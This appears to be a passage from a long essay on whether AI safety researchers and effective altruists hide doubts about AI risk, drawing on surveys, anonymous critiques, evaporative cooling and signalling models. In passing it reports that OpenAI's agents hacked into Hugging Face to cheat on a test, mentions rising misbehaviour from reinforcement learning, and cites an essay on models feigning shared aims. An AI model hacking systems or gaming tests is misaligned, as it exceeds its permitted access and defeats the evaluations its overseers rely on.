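The best evidence on whether it occurs in AI safety is an AE Studio survey, which also asked researchers about their funding. In early 2024, AE Studio recruited about 125 alignment researchers and 250 effective altruists who did not do technical alignment work, almost all of them through posts on LessWrong and the EA Forum. It promised to give $40 to charity for each eligible participant.

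*Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) describes the half of the survey that researchers answered. Respondents rated statements beginning "I think" on a five-point scale from strongly disagree to strongly agree, and later rated the same statements beginning "I think the community believes". Respondents included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, and 18% helped to lead an alignment organisation. Most were under 30, and only about 40% had been involved for two years or more.

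| Question | Respondents' own view | What they expected of others |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers: are capabilities and alignment work incompatible? | Mostly no | Mostly yes |
| Researchers: will AGI arrive within five years? | Mostly no | Mostly yes |
| Researchers: will alignment make significant progress before AGI? | More hopeful | Less hopeful |
| Effective altruists: how promising is work on AI risk, from 1 to 5? | 3.84 on average | 4.43 on average |
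| Effective altruists: should causes concerned with the far future come first? | About 25% agreed | Over 40% would agree |

The researchers predicted very well which lines of alignment research their colleagues would find promising. But in every mistake in the table, respondents thought the people around them were more alarmed, or more devoted to AI and the far future, than they were themselves.

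We would expect this if the most worried people write the most. AE Studio suggests that judging the movement's opinion by its spending was another source of the effective altruists' mistake. Their predictions were closer to the distribution of grants than to other members' answers.

The survey result may have had nothing to do with fear. A researcher who openly says he expects AGI in 2040 could still believe, from reading the forums, that most of his colleagues expect it sooner. The survey didn't ask whether respondents had ever hidden an opinion or compare their answers with their public statements. The respondents weren't secretly sceptical of AI risk, either. More than 60% supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development, and they generally thought that alignment research was not on course to succeed in time.

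The answers about capabilities are also easy to over-interpret. Researchers rejected two statements: that alignment and capabilities are mutually exclusive goals, and that nobody should do alignment research if it might also advance capabilities. Someone could reject both and still think that a friend shouldn't join Mechanize.

The respondents may even have been right about the community, if the sample was unrepresentative. AE Studio treated the average answer of 125 volunteers as the truth about the field. If the most pessimistic researchers were less inclined to fill in the survey, the community's views may have been closer to the predictions than to the answers. I think it's more likely that the respondents misjudged the community, since they guessed so accurately on other subjects, but the survey can't rule out a skewed sample.

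People could still stay silent because they misjudge what their colleagues think. Someone who wrongly believes that nearly all his colleagues expect AGI within five years may not argue for a later date because he fears their disapproval, even though most of them would agree with him. The survey contains no evidence that this fear deterred anyone.

The answers are more than two years old, and AI has advanced so quickly since then that many researchers must have changed their minds about timing. Later polls don't provide up-to-date answers. In 2026 Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML), a group that wants AI systems to care about all sentient beings, polled 14 researchers privately and then collected 1,444 votes across 15 questions on the EA Forum. When inviting people to vote, CaML explained that its organisers had noticed "very different intuitions" about where the alignment community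 stood. But the polls asked respondents only for their own opinions, and mostly about animals, benchmarks and the risk of AI causing suffering on a vast scale.

The poll also shows how easily one could mistake a difference between samples for an effect of privacy. The private panel leaned towards saying that extra work on that risk of vast suffering mattered more than extra work on existential risk, while the Forum's users leaned the other way. A reader pointed out that about five of the 14 panellists worked mainly on animal welfare or the possible sentience of AI systems, so they were likely to answer differently whether or not their answers were private.

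### Two people who kept their doubts private

Motives are clearer in accounts by individuals. In 2022 a Finnish data scientist wrote on the EA Forum that she had avoided forming an opinion on AI risk for years. She had a master's degree in machine learning, worked in the industry and helped organise effective altruists in Finland. At first she told people she hadn't read enough to judge. Later she decided she wasn't talented enough to work on the problem, so her opinion of it didn't matter. When she read the standard books and took a course on AI safety, she remained unconvinced and couldn't work out why others were convinced.

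In discussions she found herself playing a person who used the right jargon and talked about AI safety as something "we" should work on. After her course meetings, she felt relieved that nobody had noticed she was pretending. The pretence also stopped her from thinking, because new arguments changed the views of the person she was playing but not her own.

She was afraid that concluding AI risk didn't matter would mean the movement she loved had made an enormous mistake, and that she might have to leave it. If she stayed, she would have to choose in every conversation between being honest and being able to work with people. She also worried that her friends would think she didn't care about the future of humanity.

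Kuran's model does not cover this case, because he takes people's private views as given and asks only whether they will reveal them. Her fear affected her earlier, by keeping her from finding out what she thought. An anonymous survey would have accurately recorded her as undecided, not as a hidden sceptic.

Her uncertainty also misled others. Several members of her group had deferred to her because she knew about machine learning, and one had started taking AI risk less seriously as a result. Others told her they weren't technical enough to judge. When everyone in a small group waits for someone better qualified, a long time can pass before anyone states a view.

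The penalty was much smaller than she had feared. When she asked her friends, they told her after a few hours' discussion that they would still want her as a friend and in the group, at least unless she began to work actively against AI safety. She decided that the pressure to have a coherent opinion had come mostly from herself. The designer of the course she had taken liked her post and corrected a passage in the curriculum that she had criticised. But she was a volunteer with a job elsewhere, and someone paid by a safety charity could not have settled the matter by talking to friends.

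The second account, *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, is by someone who did work in the field, at an organisation focused on AI safety. It describes the author's reaction to the news that in July 2026 OpenAI's agents had hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on a test. The author had put the chance of catastrophe at 5% to 15%, but "deep down" had doubted that extinction or a serious loss of control could happen in the next few years. While helping to make a video about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the author had found the book increasingly silly.

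So a person can hold serious doubts while producing material for a safety organisation, without its readers knowing. But the author doesn't mention fear of colleagues or of losing the job, and attributes the doubts to weak technical understanding and a wish for an emotionally bearable position. Keeping the job wasn't clearly dishonest either, since a 5% chance of catastrophe is reason enough to try to prevent one.

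The timing of the post matters more than its explanation, because the author admitted the doubts only after they had gone, when the admission carried little risk. A former sceptic convinced by events is a persuasive advocate for the cause, and may even be tempted to exaggerate his earlier scepticism. A colleague whose doubts had grown that summer would have had no comparable reason to publish.

Other people became more worried at the same time. *Why I've changed my view on AI in the last 3 months* (2026) describes its writer as visibly shaken on first hearing about the hack, and more so as details emerged. These two writers describe a real change in what they felt after a major event. From a distance, a wave of such announcements might look like one of Kuran's bandwagons, in which people finally admit to fears they had long hidden, and some employees of frontier labs may have been doing that.

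Pride can also delay people from saying they have changed their minds. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, a long-standing sceptic of AI safety admits not wanting to take the "ego hit" of having been wrong. A believer who has spent ten years warning of catastrophe would presumably find it at least as hard to admit a mistake, even if friends were kind about it.

### Critics who hide their names

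The most direct testimony about fear is anonymous. In January 2023 a group of effective altruists published *Doing EA Better*, a very long criticism of how the movement thinks, governs itself and distributes money. The group expected many members to agree with much of it, but believed they had kept quiet because speaking up would risk their careers, their access to the movement's events and any chance of future funding. The group said it stayed anonymous for the same reason.

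The extract *EA is very open to some kinds of critique* distinguishes "shallow" criticism from "deep". A shallow critic might argue that effective altruism should rate some charity's programme 12% higher. A deep critic says that one of the movement's basic ways of working is wrong, or attacks a prominent person's ideas. According to the extract, effective altruists welcomed the first kind and resisted the second, so deep critics learned to disguise their objections as naive questions.

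Their example was a pseudonymous entry to a 2022 contest for criticism of effective altruism. Its author, who feared for their career, warned against conflicts of interest and against relying on cryptocurrency billionaires such as Sam Bankman-Fried, but won no prize. Someone else posted a comment giving reasons to be wary of Bankman-Fried, then deleted it after many readers voted it down. Bankman-Fried's company, FTX, collapsed later that year. If fear or unpopularity kept other people from giving similar warnings, their silence did the movement serious harm.

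The group knew that major funders had promised not to punish criticism, and believed them. But its members noticed which projects got money, how similar the grantmakers' opinions were, and how many of them knew one another. They also cited the trouble that Cremer and Kemp had described. An applicant who admitted heretical views to one funder might find that every other funder had heard about them. The profile of the group's shared account, ConcernedEAs, said its members would probably remain anonymous until someone made a real sacrifice to show that deep criticism was safe.

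A former researcher at a leading effective altruist organisation replied that the argument was partly circular, because the group had published anonymously and then used its own anonymity as evidence that critics must hide. He gave counterexamples, including a teenager whom the movement had rewarded handsomely for criticising its views on economic growth. Another reader asked for one example of a good deep critique that the movement had failed to consider properly. The group answered that nobody should expect many examples, because the criticism that fear suppresses never appears.

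Both sides have a point, but neither can prove it with published posts. The group's fear was evidently sincere, since its members gave up credit for a great deal of work by staying anonymous. But sincere fear is poor evidence of what would have happened to them if they had signed their names. It is even weaker evidence about people who have changed their minds on AI, because *Doing EA Better* attacked the movement's methods and the concentration of its money, and someone terrified of AI could make all the same complaints.

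### Sceptics who speak, and prizes for dissent

Any costs of publicly doubting AI risk don't deter everyone. Plenty of people have done so under their own names, including Jaime Sevilla and Matthew Barnett while they worked at Epoch AI. The EA Forum also hosts posts such as *Red teaming existential risk from AI*, which argues that fear of extinction distracts people from harms AI is already doing and that long-range forecasts made with little confidence should be dismissed.

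Funders have even paid for dissent. The 2022 criticism contest awarded $120,000 to 31 of its 341 entries. One of the top prizes went to Jennifer Lin for reviewing a model that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) had used to forecast when transformative AI would arrive. The judges therefore rewarded a technical challenge to an important argument about AI, though *Doing EA Better* might call that challenge shallow.

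Later in 2022, FTX's charitable fund offered up to $1.5 million for arguments that would substantially change its estimates about AI, but FTX collapsed before the fund could pay. Open Philanthropy held a contest in 2023 and gave $225,000 to six entries. The two first prizes, of $50,000 each, went to sceptical arguments. Three economists won one for arguing that interest rates would be higher if financial markets expected transformative AI within 30 years. Quintin Pope won the other for disputing the use of human evolution as evidence that AI systems will suddenly acquire dangerous abilities and goals. Another winning essay gave a less than 1% chance that a model would pretend to share its developers' aims.

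The contest was open to believers as well as sceptics. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who is very worried about AI, says in *AI 14 a very good sentence* that he submitted four entries on the probability of doom. An open contest is better evidence of tolerance than one held to collect token opposition, because the sceptics had to beat believers.

Any effect of the essays on the funder's priorities is harder to find. Its commitments to technical AI safety, security and recruitment more than doubled between 2024 and 2025. The judges may have admired the essays' arguments without accepting them, and events in AI may have influenced the funder more than the essays did.

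The prizes are good evidence that a funder was willing to reward doubt, and they weaken the claim that funders routinely punish it. They are less useful to a doubter who already has a job in the field. A one-time prize does not replace a salary that a grant pays every year, and the judges cannot promise how his manager or housemates will react.

### Why the published record can't settle it

A researcher who never questions AI risk in public may believe the risk is real. He may also have doubts that he finds too boring or too uncertain to write about, or that he is afraid to share. Outsiders can't tell these cases apart. The accounts above come from people who eventually spoke, so they don't show how many others stayed silent.

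Doubters' silence also makes it hard to tell whether their fear is justified. If every frightened doubter stays silent, none of them is punished, and the community looks tolerant. The sceptics who do speak, such as Sevilla, are likely to be those with the least to lose. It is just as easy to overestimate hidden doubt, because anyone with an unpopular opinion can claim that a silent majority agrees with him and take the absence of supporters as confirmation of how frightened they are.

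Fear of losing money or friends probably keeps some effective altruists from criticising the movement openly. Several have said so, and a larger number hinted at it in private messages to Cremer. The same fear may silence some people who have stopped believing in AI risk, but I know of no well-documented case of an employee in the field who lost that belief and hid it for fear of colleagues. There is no basis for estimating how many people have hidden such a change of mind.

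### How researchers could find out

A list experiment lets people reveal an opinion without admitting to it. Researchers randomly divide respondents into two groups. One group sees four harmless statements, such as "I have worked in more than one country", and each person reports only how many are true of them. The other group sees the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "I no longer think AI could cause human extinction". If the first group averages 2.1 and the second 2.3, about 20% of respondents hold the sensitive view. Subtracting the share who say so openly gives an estimate of how many are hiding it.

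Answers to such lists vary a lot between people, so the method needs large samples, and AI safety is a small field. With a typical spread (a standard deviation of one statement), researchers would need about 6,000 respondents to estimate the share of doubters to within five percentage points. Even if all of the field's roughly 1,100 full-time workers took part, the margin of error would be about 12 points. Researchers could then detect a large hidden faction, but they could not distinguish a 5% share of doubters from a 15% share.

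A simpler experiment would vary who sees the answers. Half the respondents would answer anonymously, and the other half would first agree to let colleagues see their answers and names. If the second group reported more worry, the difference would measure the effect of being seen. Some people would refuse to take part, and researchers would have to report how many refused in each group. Adding AE Studio's second question, about what the community believes, would show whether people who hide their doubts also overestimate how unusual those doubts are.

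Researchers could measure the real penalty separately by asking grantmakers and hiring managers to rate invented applicants with the same skills but different opinions about AI risk. They could also ask people in the field to predict the ratings. If sceptical applicants scored nearly as well as believers despite predictions that they would do badly, the problem would be mostly fear. Doubters would be right to worry if the sceptics did score badly. Raters who guessed the purpose might treat sceptics more favourably than usual, so each should see only one version of an applicant.

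None of these methods would reach people who have already left. To reach them, someone would have to enrol a panel of members when they join and question them every year, whether or not they stay. The questions should cover what they believe, whom they have told, where they work and how many friends they have lost. The panel should also include people who leave for unrelated reasons, such as a sick parent, for comparison. An organisation that neither gives nor receives safety grants should keep the data. In such a small field, an employer, a job title and a year of arrival could be enough to identify someone, so the organisation could publish only totals.

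Publishing the results might change what people say. Dale Miller recounts how support for Prohibition in the United States collapsed once opinion polls showed how many people opposed it. But he cautions that correcting a mistaken belief about the majority often fails to change behaviour, because a minority's disapproval can be enough to keep people quiet. A doubter may learn that nine out of ten colleagues wouldn't mind his opinion and still say nothing if the tenth decides whether he gets a grant.

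## How far could silence and departures distort what the community seems to believe?

Nobody knows how many people in AI safety hide their doubts, but we can work out how much difference hidden doubts would make. Departures can also distort what the community seems to believe, because a sceptic who has left no longer argues at staff meetings or answers surveys of members. The worked examples here use invented numbers to show how large these distortions could get, not to estimate how large they are.

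### When doubters speak less often than believers

Suppose a community has 1,000 members, of whom 800 accept the case for AI risk and 200 doubt it. Half of the believers say publicly what they think, but only one in ten doubters does. An outsider then hears from 400 believers and 20 doubters, so doubters seem to make up just under 5% of the community instead of 20%.

An outsider who knew how often each side spoke could correct for the distortion. If one in ten doubters and one in two believers speak, 20 outspoken doubters imply 200 in all, and 400 outspoken believers imply 800, so doubters make up 20% of the community. The ratio between the two rates is enough to calculate this share. If believers are five times as likely to speak, the outsider can count each outspoken doubter five times, which gives 100 doubters to 400 believers, or 20% again.

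The answer depends heavily on that ratio, which nobody has measured for AI safety. The table shows what the outsider would conclude from the same 420 voices under different assumptions.

| How much likelier he thinks believers are to speak | Share of doubters he infers |
|---|---|
| No likelier | 5% |
| Twice as likely | 9% |
| Five times (correct in this example) | 20% |
| Ten times | 33% |
| Twenty times | 50% |

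The same evidence can therefore seem to support both a believer who assumes that everyone speaks freely and a sceptic who imagines that half the field secretly agrees with him.

In a small organisation, even the right ratio may be useless. Among 50 people with the same mix of opinions, there would be ten doubters and a 35% chance that none of them speaks. If none does, a manager who multiplies the number of doubters heard by the ratio will still get zero.

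### Why listeners may not allow for silence

The economist Glenn Loury explained in *Self-Censorship in Public Discourse* (1994) why people who do hear a doubter may draw the wrong conclusion about the other members. Communities use what members say to judge whether they share the group's values. The members who share those values most also tend to care most about staying in good standing, so once the group starts to penalise an opinion, they have the most to lose by voicing it and keep quiet. The people who still voice it are mostly those who no longer mind what the group thinks of them.

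In the example, suppose that 150 of the 200 doubters still share the community's aims and the other 50 have lost patience with it. Six of the loyal doubters and 14 of the estranged ones speak up. That makes 20 speakers, as before, but 70% of them are estranged, compared with 25% of all doubters. A manager who has met several of the speakers will reasonably conclude that doubt usually comes with hostility. Loyal doubters can see that he will assume they are hostile too, which gives them another reason to stay silent, and their silence leaves his impression uncorrected.

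Loury gives the example of American campuses in the 1980s, where activists wanted universities to sell their shares in companies that did business in South Africa. The most visible opponent of economic sanctions was the apartheid government, so a university president who thought sanctions would hurt black South Africans could hardly say so without appearing to side with it. Even Helen Suzman, who had spent her life fighting apartheid but opposed sanctions, did not get a serious hearing from American activists. An AI safety researcher who considers a particular AI law useless may likewise find that most of the people who agree with her are lobbyists for the labs.

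In a formal model by the economist Stephen Morris, this kind of suspicion can silence even someone who cares only about good decisions. The adviser in *Political Correctness* (2001) has some evidence about the right decision and wants the same outcome as the person she advises. But that person can't tell her apart from a biased adviser, who wants the same decision whatever the evidence. In the case of AI, the question could be whether the risk is low, and the biased adviser could be someone with shares in an AI lab who would always say it is.

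Suppose the honest adviser's evidence is right 80% of the time, and her listener starts out undecided. If she tells him the risk is low and he is certain that she is honest, he will put the chance that she is right at 80%. If he thinks there is a 30% chance that she is biased, that drops to 66%, and at a 60% chance of bias it drops to about 58%.

Her reputation therefore determines how much her advice will count next time, and saying "low" always damages it, because biased advisers say it more often. Being proved right can change the size of the damage, but saying "high" would still have been better for her reputation. If future decisions matter enough to her, she will say "high" whatever her evidence suggests. The biased adviser then has no reason to keep saying "low", since nobody would believe him. The listener learns nothing from either of them, even when the honest adviser thinks the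 risk is high. Pressure on doubters can therefore make sincere warnings less credible too.

Morris assumes that the listener suspects bias in only one direction. Some legislators suspect safety researchers of exaggerating to raise money, and by the same logic a researcher who wants to keep their attention has a reason to sound calmer than she feels. Her words may reach these legislators, her funder and her colleagues at once. Loury argues in his lecture *Self-Censorship, Social Information, and the Conditions of Public Reason* (2026) that when a speaker can't address her audiences separately, the harshest one determines how much she risks. Listeners then learn more from public debate about how risky each opinion is to state than about how many people hold it.

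Self-censorship can also be harmless, if listeners can tell what the speaker believes. If everyone in the field understands that "I'm less sure about timelines than I was" means "I no longer believe this", the doubter avoids some awkwardness without misleading anyone.

An experiment with students in California suggests that listeners do not fully account for what speakers hold back. For *Political Correctness, Social Image, and Information Transmission* (2024), the economist Luca Braghieri compared what students said about sensitive political subjects in private and in public. Orlando's *Political Opinions Under Pressure* reports that the public statements were 30% to 50% less informative. Braghieri also found that audiences only partly recognized the pressure on speakers, which made the loss of information worse. Campus politics may be harsher than arguments about AI, but people in AI safety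 who hear few doubts would probably also underestimate how many go unspoken.

### When doubters leave

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, described the effect of departures in *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs* (2007). Physicists can cool a cloud of trapped atoms by letting the fastest escape, which lowers the cloud's average energy. Yudkowsky suggested that a group's sceptics leave in a similar way after a scandal or a failed prediction. The remaining members are more fervent on average, even if none of them has become more fervent.

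Suppose a community has 100 members, of whom 20 put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 5%, 60 put it at 20%, and 20 put it at 60%. Their average is 25%. If 15 of the 20 least worried members leave, the average rises modestly, to about 28.5%. If all 20 leave, it reaches only 30%. The median is 20% in every case, so a survey that reported only medians would not show the effect of the departures.

The departures have a much larger effect on criticism within the group. The share of members who put the risk at 5% falls from one in five to one in 17. A randomly chosen committee of five would have a 68% chance of including at least one of them before the departures, and a 27% chance afterward. Yudkowsky thought that departures could change members' beliefs as well as the group's average, because undecided members would hear arguments from only one side. He described a mailing list for transhumanists,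 who want to enhance people through technology, where a few left-wing members insulted every libertarian. Most of the libertarians left, and opinion on the list moved to the left.

He concluded that groups should tolerate dissenters for longer than seems justified. When the most extreme dissenter leaves, someone milder becomes the outlier. If he is right, a prominent sceptic such as Jaime Sevilla makes it easier for colleagues to admit smaller doubts just by staying in his job.

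The effect depends on who leaves. If 15 of the most alarmed members go instead, the average falls from 25% to about 19%. Losing 15 sceptics changes the average less, because their 5% estimate is closer to it than the alarmed members' 60%. About nine departures like Holly Elmore's would cancel out the 15 sceptical ones.

After FTX collapsed, effective altruists argued about who would leave the movement. *EA is probably undergoing “Evaporative Cooling” right now*, a Forum post from December 2022, predicted that the least committed would leave. One commenter expected nearly the opposite, saying that the people most upset were those who took transparency and evidence most seriously. Another was extremely sceptical of the model, which as far as he knew rested on three anecdotes. Later surveys recorded who had become less involved, but not whether the leavers had been more or less convinced than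 the rest.

### The dispute over *When Prophecy Fails*

One of Yudkowsky's anecdotes comes from *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. They had joined a small group around Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago who predicted that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers. According to the book, the followers had avoided publicity until the prediction failed, then believed more firmly and began to seek converts. Festinger attributed this to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when facts contradict a belief they have made sacrifices for. Yudkowsky offered evaporative cooling as another explanation. He pointed to a member who walked out as soon as the saucer failed to land, and asked whether such a person was likely to have been an average believer.

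In *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, Kelly (2025) used Festinger's newly unsealed papers to dispute most of the story. Before the flood was due, the group had sent letters to magazines, planned a book and pressed visiting teenagers to accept that they were among the saved. The group dissolved soon after the predicted date. Martin told a UFO magazine that she hadn't really expected spacemen to pick her up physically. Her followers later compiled 24 volumes of her teachings, none of which defends the prophecy.

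The researchers had also helped cause what they described. Members regarded Riecken as spiritually important and called him Brother Henry. On the night of the failure, he pressed them to admit the prophecy was wrong, mocked Martin's first attempt to explain it, and left the house. When he came back and announced his doubts were gone, Martin cheered up and wrote a new message saying the group's goodness had persuaded God to cancel the flood. The book treats this message as evidence that her belief had survived.

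Some people think Kelly's findings are less damaging than he does. The historian Aaron Gulyas, quoted in The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, says that Martin and her closest followers became more committed to UFOs in general. *Cognitive Dissonance and Journalism* (2026), a column reposted by QOSHE, argues that the theory rests on thousands of later experiments and never predicted that beliefs would always intensify or stay intense. In LessWrong's discussion of *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, a commenter who had read neither the book nor the archive suspected that Kelly had somewhat oversold the discrepancy.

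Whatever happened in Martin's house, evaporative cooling still follows from arithmetic, because any group that loses its least convinced members will be more convinced on average. But Yudkowsky began from the claim that groups often come back stronger after a severe shock, which now looks doubtful. Kelly lists several studies in which failed predictions weakened groups or made them recruit less, including two of the Jehovah's Witnesses. He adds that researchers can find surviving groups more easily than defunct ones, so the literature exaggerates how often groups survive. If a prediction about AI failed badly, the safety community might shrink without leaving a more fervent core.

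### Two communities that sound alike

The more people stand to lose by leaving, the fewer doubters leave and the more reason those who stay have to hide what they think. When they have little to lose, many doubters go, and those who remain can speak more freely. The table applies this to the community of 1,000 with 200 doubters.

| | Leaving is costly | Leaving is cheap |
|---|---|---|
| Doubters who leave | 0 | 150 |
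| Doubters still inside | 200 of 1,000 | 50 of 850 |
| Chance that a doubter inside speaks | 1 in 10 | 1 in 2 |
| Doubters among the public voices | 20 of 420 (5%) | 25 of 425 (6%) |
| Doubters in an honest anonymous survey of members | 20% | 6% |

An outsider who listened to both communities would think them equally united. Only the second community's members would agree as much as they seemed to, and the outsider would not know that 150 former members had considered the case for AI risk, rejected it and left. An anonymous survey or a search for former members would distinguish the two communities.

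Jo remained a Jehovah's Witness for 18 years after her doubts began. AI safety probably has some members who stay despite their doubts and others who leave. An engineer with doubts can quickly find another job and leave the field, while an organiser with doubts may stay and say little.

Making departures easier would therefore not be enough to improve the community's thinking, because it would reduce hidden doubt partly by removing the doubters. To keep their criticism, the community would also have to make it safer to disagree and stay. For example, a manager might promise employees in advance that doubts won't affect anyone's contract.

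### The arguments that only believers hear

A community's views can become lopsided even if nobody is afraid to speak and nobody leaves. Philip Trammell, an economist, pointed out that most people who find the first arguments for an unusual claim unconvincing don't stay to hear the rest, because they have other things to do. Those who are convinced read on, so most people who know the later arguments found the earlier ones convincing.

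Suppose 1,000 people hear the first of five arguments for AI risk, and each argument persuades 70% of those who hear it, while the rest lose interest.

| Argument | People who hear it | People who drop out |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1,000 | 300 |
| Second | 700 | 210 |
| Third | 490 | 147 |
| Fourth | 343 | 103 |
| Fifth | 240 | 72 |

At the end, 168 people accept all five arguments, which is 70% of those who heard all five but only 17% of those who heard the first. If the 72 who rejected the last argument leave the discussion, everyone still in it will accept the whole case.

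Believers will also be more confident than they should be. Whichever argument a sceptic rejects, 70% of the people who heard it accepted it, and so did everyone who now works in the field. Each objection therefore looks like a mistake made by a minority, even though 83% of the original audience had some objection. Believers may decide that sceptics haven't engaged with the arguments, which is often true, because most sceptics stopped listening early.

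Trammell's filter would operate even if the claim were true. Few people who find evolution implausible become biologists, and people don't generally think less of biology for that. The filter shows only that agreement among experts on AI risk is weaker evidence than it looks, because people who already agreed were more likely to become experts.

The filter doesn't remove every well-informed critic. Matthew Barnett, Quintin Pope and several others know the arguments very well and reject important parts of them. Sceptics also have filters of their own. A machine-learning student who finds the first argument they hear for AI risk silly may join a capabilities team and never meet a colleague who could explain the next one.

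The best test would be to pay people to hear both sides out, whatever they thought of the opening arguments. The Forecasting Research Institute came fairly close in 2022, when it ran a tournament for specialists and "superforecasters", people with excellent records of prediction. Participants discussed threats to humanity for months and could win prizes for persuasive arguments. The discussion did little to bring the two groups' forecasts closer. At the end, the median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

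That is roughly what we would expect from Trammell's filter, since people who might otherwise have dropped out kept listening and remained unpersuaded. But the superforecasters weren't a random sample either. They were skilled mainly at forecasting questions that resolve within a few years, and they gave these answers before ChatGPT appeared.

### Pressures that make the community look calmer

Silence can hide the most worried people as well as sceptics. Frontier lab employees have described keeping quiet about their fears, and a researcher who expects extinction may worry about sounding mad to a legislator. Suppose that in the group of 100, people at both extremes speak with probability 0.1 and those in the middle with probability 0.5. An outsider would hear from two people who put the risk at 5%, 30 who put it at 20%, and two who put it at 60%. Their average estimate would be about 21%,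 below the group's true average of 25%. If only the least worried were reluctant, and everyone else spoke with probability 0.5, the average would be about 29%. In both cases the group would sound more united than it is, but whether the average is too low or too high depends on which extreme is more afraid to speak.

Yudkowsky thinks the pressure to sound moderate has been strong. He has argued that researchers around Coefficient Giving settled on figures that let them seem reasonable to one another. His examples are a median forecast of about 2050 for AI that could transform the economy, and Joe Carlsmith's early estimate of a 5% risk of catastrophe. He says people whose beliefs follow reality end up looking extreme.

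Carlsmith's later move to a double-digit estimate fits this account, but he may instead have changed his mind as evidence came in. Other LessWrong users pointed out that Yudkowsky had misdescribed part of Carlsmith's report, and that calling a mistake obvious years later adds nothing to having predicted it correctly. One also thought Yudkowsky's confidence encouraged some readers to adopt very high estimates without working them out. If so, social pressure could produce errors both among moderates who copy each other and among pessimists who copy Yudkowsky.

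New arrivals can also offset departures. After 15 sceptics leave the group of 100, the average is 28.5%. If 100 recruits then join with an average estimate of 20%, the overall average falls to about 24%, lower than before anyone left. A growing field can therefore lose sceptics every year without its average estimate rising. Recruits who join because something has just frightened them would raise the average instead.

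### Why few people may have left in 2026

If few people gave up their concern about AI in 2026, high exit costs could explain it, but a simpler explanation is that events gave them little reason to change their minds. *The Education of a Doomer* (Borretti, 8 September 2026) explains how a blogger who had been excited about AI became extremely worried about it. Borretti had hoped that making AI safe would be an ordinary engineering problem. But as companies relied more on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding results, serious incidents of misbehaviour became more common and had worse consequences.

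Borretti had also assumed that people would want to stay in control of AI. That assumption weakened as Borretti watched friends and strangers consult chatbots like oracles, and programmers hand over work that used to teach them to think. Borretti now expects people to give AI systems power willingly, because the systems will seem wiser than they are. A sceptic could dispute each of these arguments from experience, but they don't read like the work of someone under group pressure.

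Dylan Matthews, a former Vox journalist, made a similar admission in 2026. In 2015 he had criticised effective altruists for being distracted by a technology that didn't exist. Most of those he knew thought the article was very bad, and he disliked the conflict, but he still believed he had a point. He now says he was obviously wrong not to take AI seriously. He works for Coefficient Giving, so his new opinion suits his employer, but anyone can check the progress in AI that he cites.

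Both accounts appeared in the same year that two other writers described how news of the Hugging Face attack had frightened them. Four people who chose to publish can't show how opinion moved overall. Still, hidden doubt could explain a sudden movement towards concern only if the penalty for admitting doubt had risen sharply in 2026, and there is no sign that it did.

The previous year had given believers more reason to relax. Many users found OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, disappointing, and Trump administration officials declared that the doomers had been wrong. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* reports interviews with 20 people who study or advocate AI safety. They remained committed, but most said they expected dangerous systems slightly later than they had a year before, so they were willing to tell a reporter when a forecast had become more reassuring. However, a journalist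 looking for the movement's best-known figures would have missed anyone who had quietly left it that autumn.

### What AI researchers outside the community think

Surveys of AI researchers in general offer a comparison, because most of these researchers don't depend on safety funders or have many friends in the movement. In late 2023, AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. The median respondent put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or something similarly permanent and severe, at 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. Between 38% and 51% of respondents put it at 10% or more.

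The safety community's silences and departures can't fully explain concern about AI, because many researchers with little to gain from that concern share it. But their typical estimate is far below Elmore's 50% to 60%, and even further below the figures given by the gloomiest people at MIRI.

The outside researchers aren't neutral either, because they earn their living by advancing AI, and some may play down its dangers, as Bengio once did. Only about 15% of the people AI Impacts contacted took part, and those who worry about AI may have been more willing to answer a survey about its future. AI Impacts belongs to the safety community, though it asked about many subjects besides extinction. The survey is three years old, so it is weak evidence of what researchers think after the events of 2026.

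### How much to discount a consensus

Even after correcting for silence, a large majority may still believe in the risk. In the first example, the true share of doubters is four times what the outsider hears, but 80% of the members still believe in it. A doubt also doesn't count for more because it is hidden. Some silent doubters may have excellent objections, and others may have misunderstood the argument and never given anyone a chance to explain it.

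Suppose a legislator puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20%, then learns that nearly all safety researchers are worried about one. If he thinks real danger would make this agreement four times as likely, he should raise his estimate to 50%. If he later discovers that fear, departures and self-selection would have produced the same agreement whether or not AI was dangerous, he should return to 20%. He has no reason to go lower, because the pressures on researchers don't affect what AI systems will be able to do. To move further in either direction, he would have to look at the arguments themselves and at evidence such as tests of how AI models behave.
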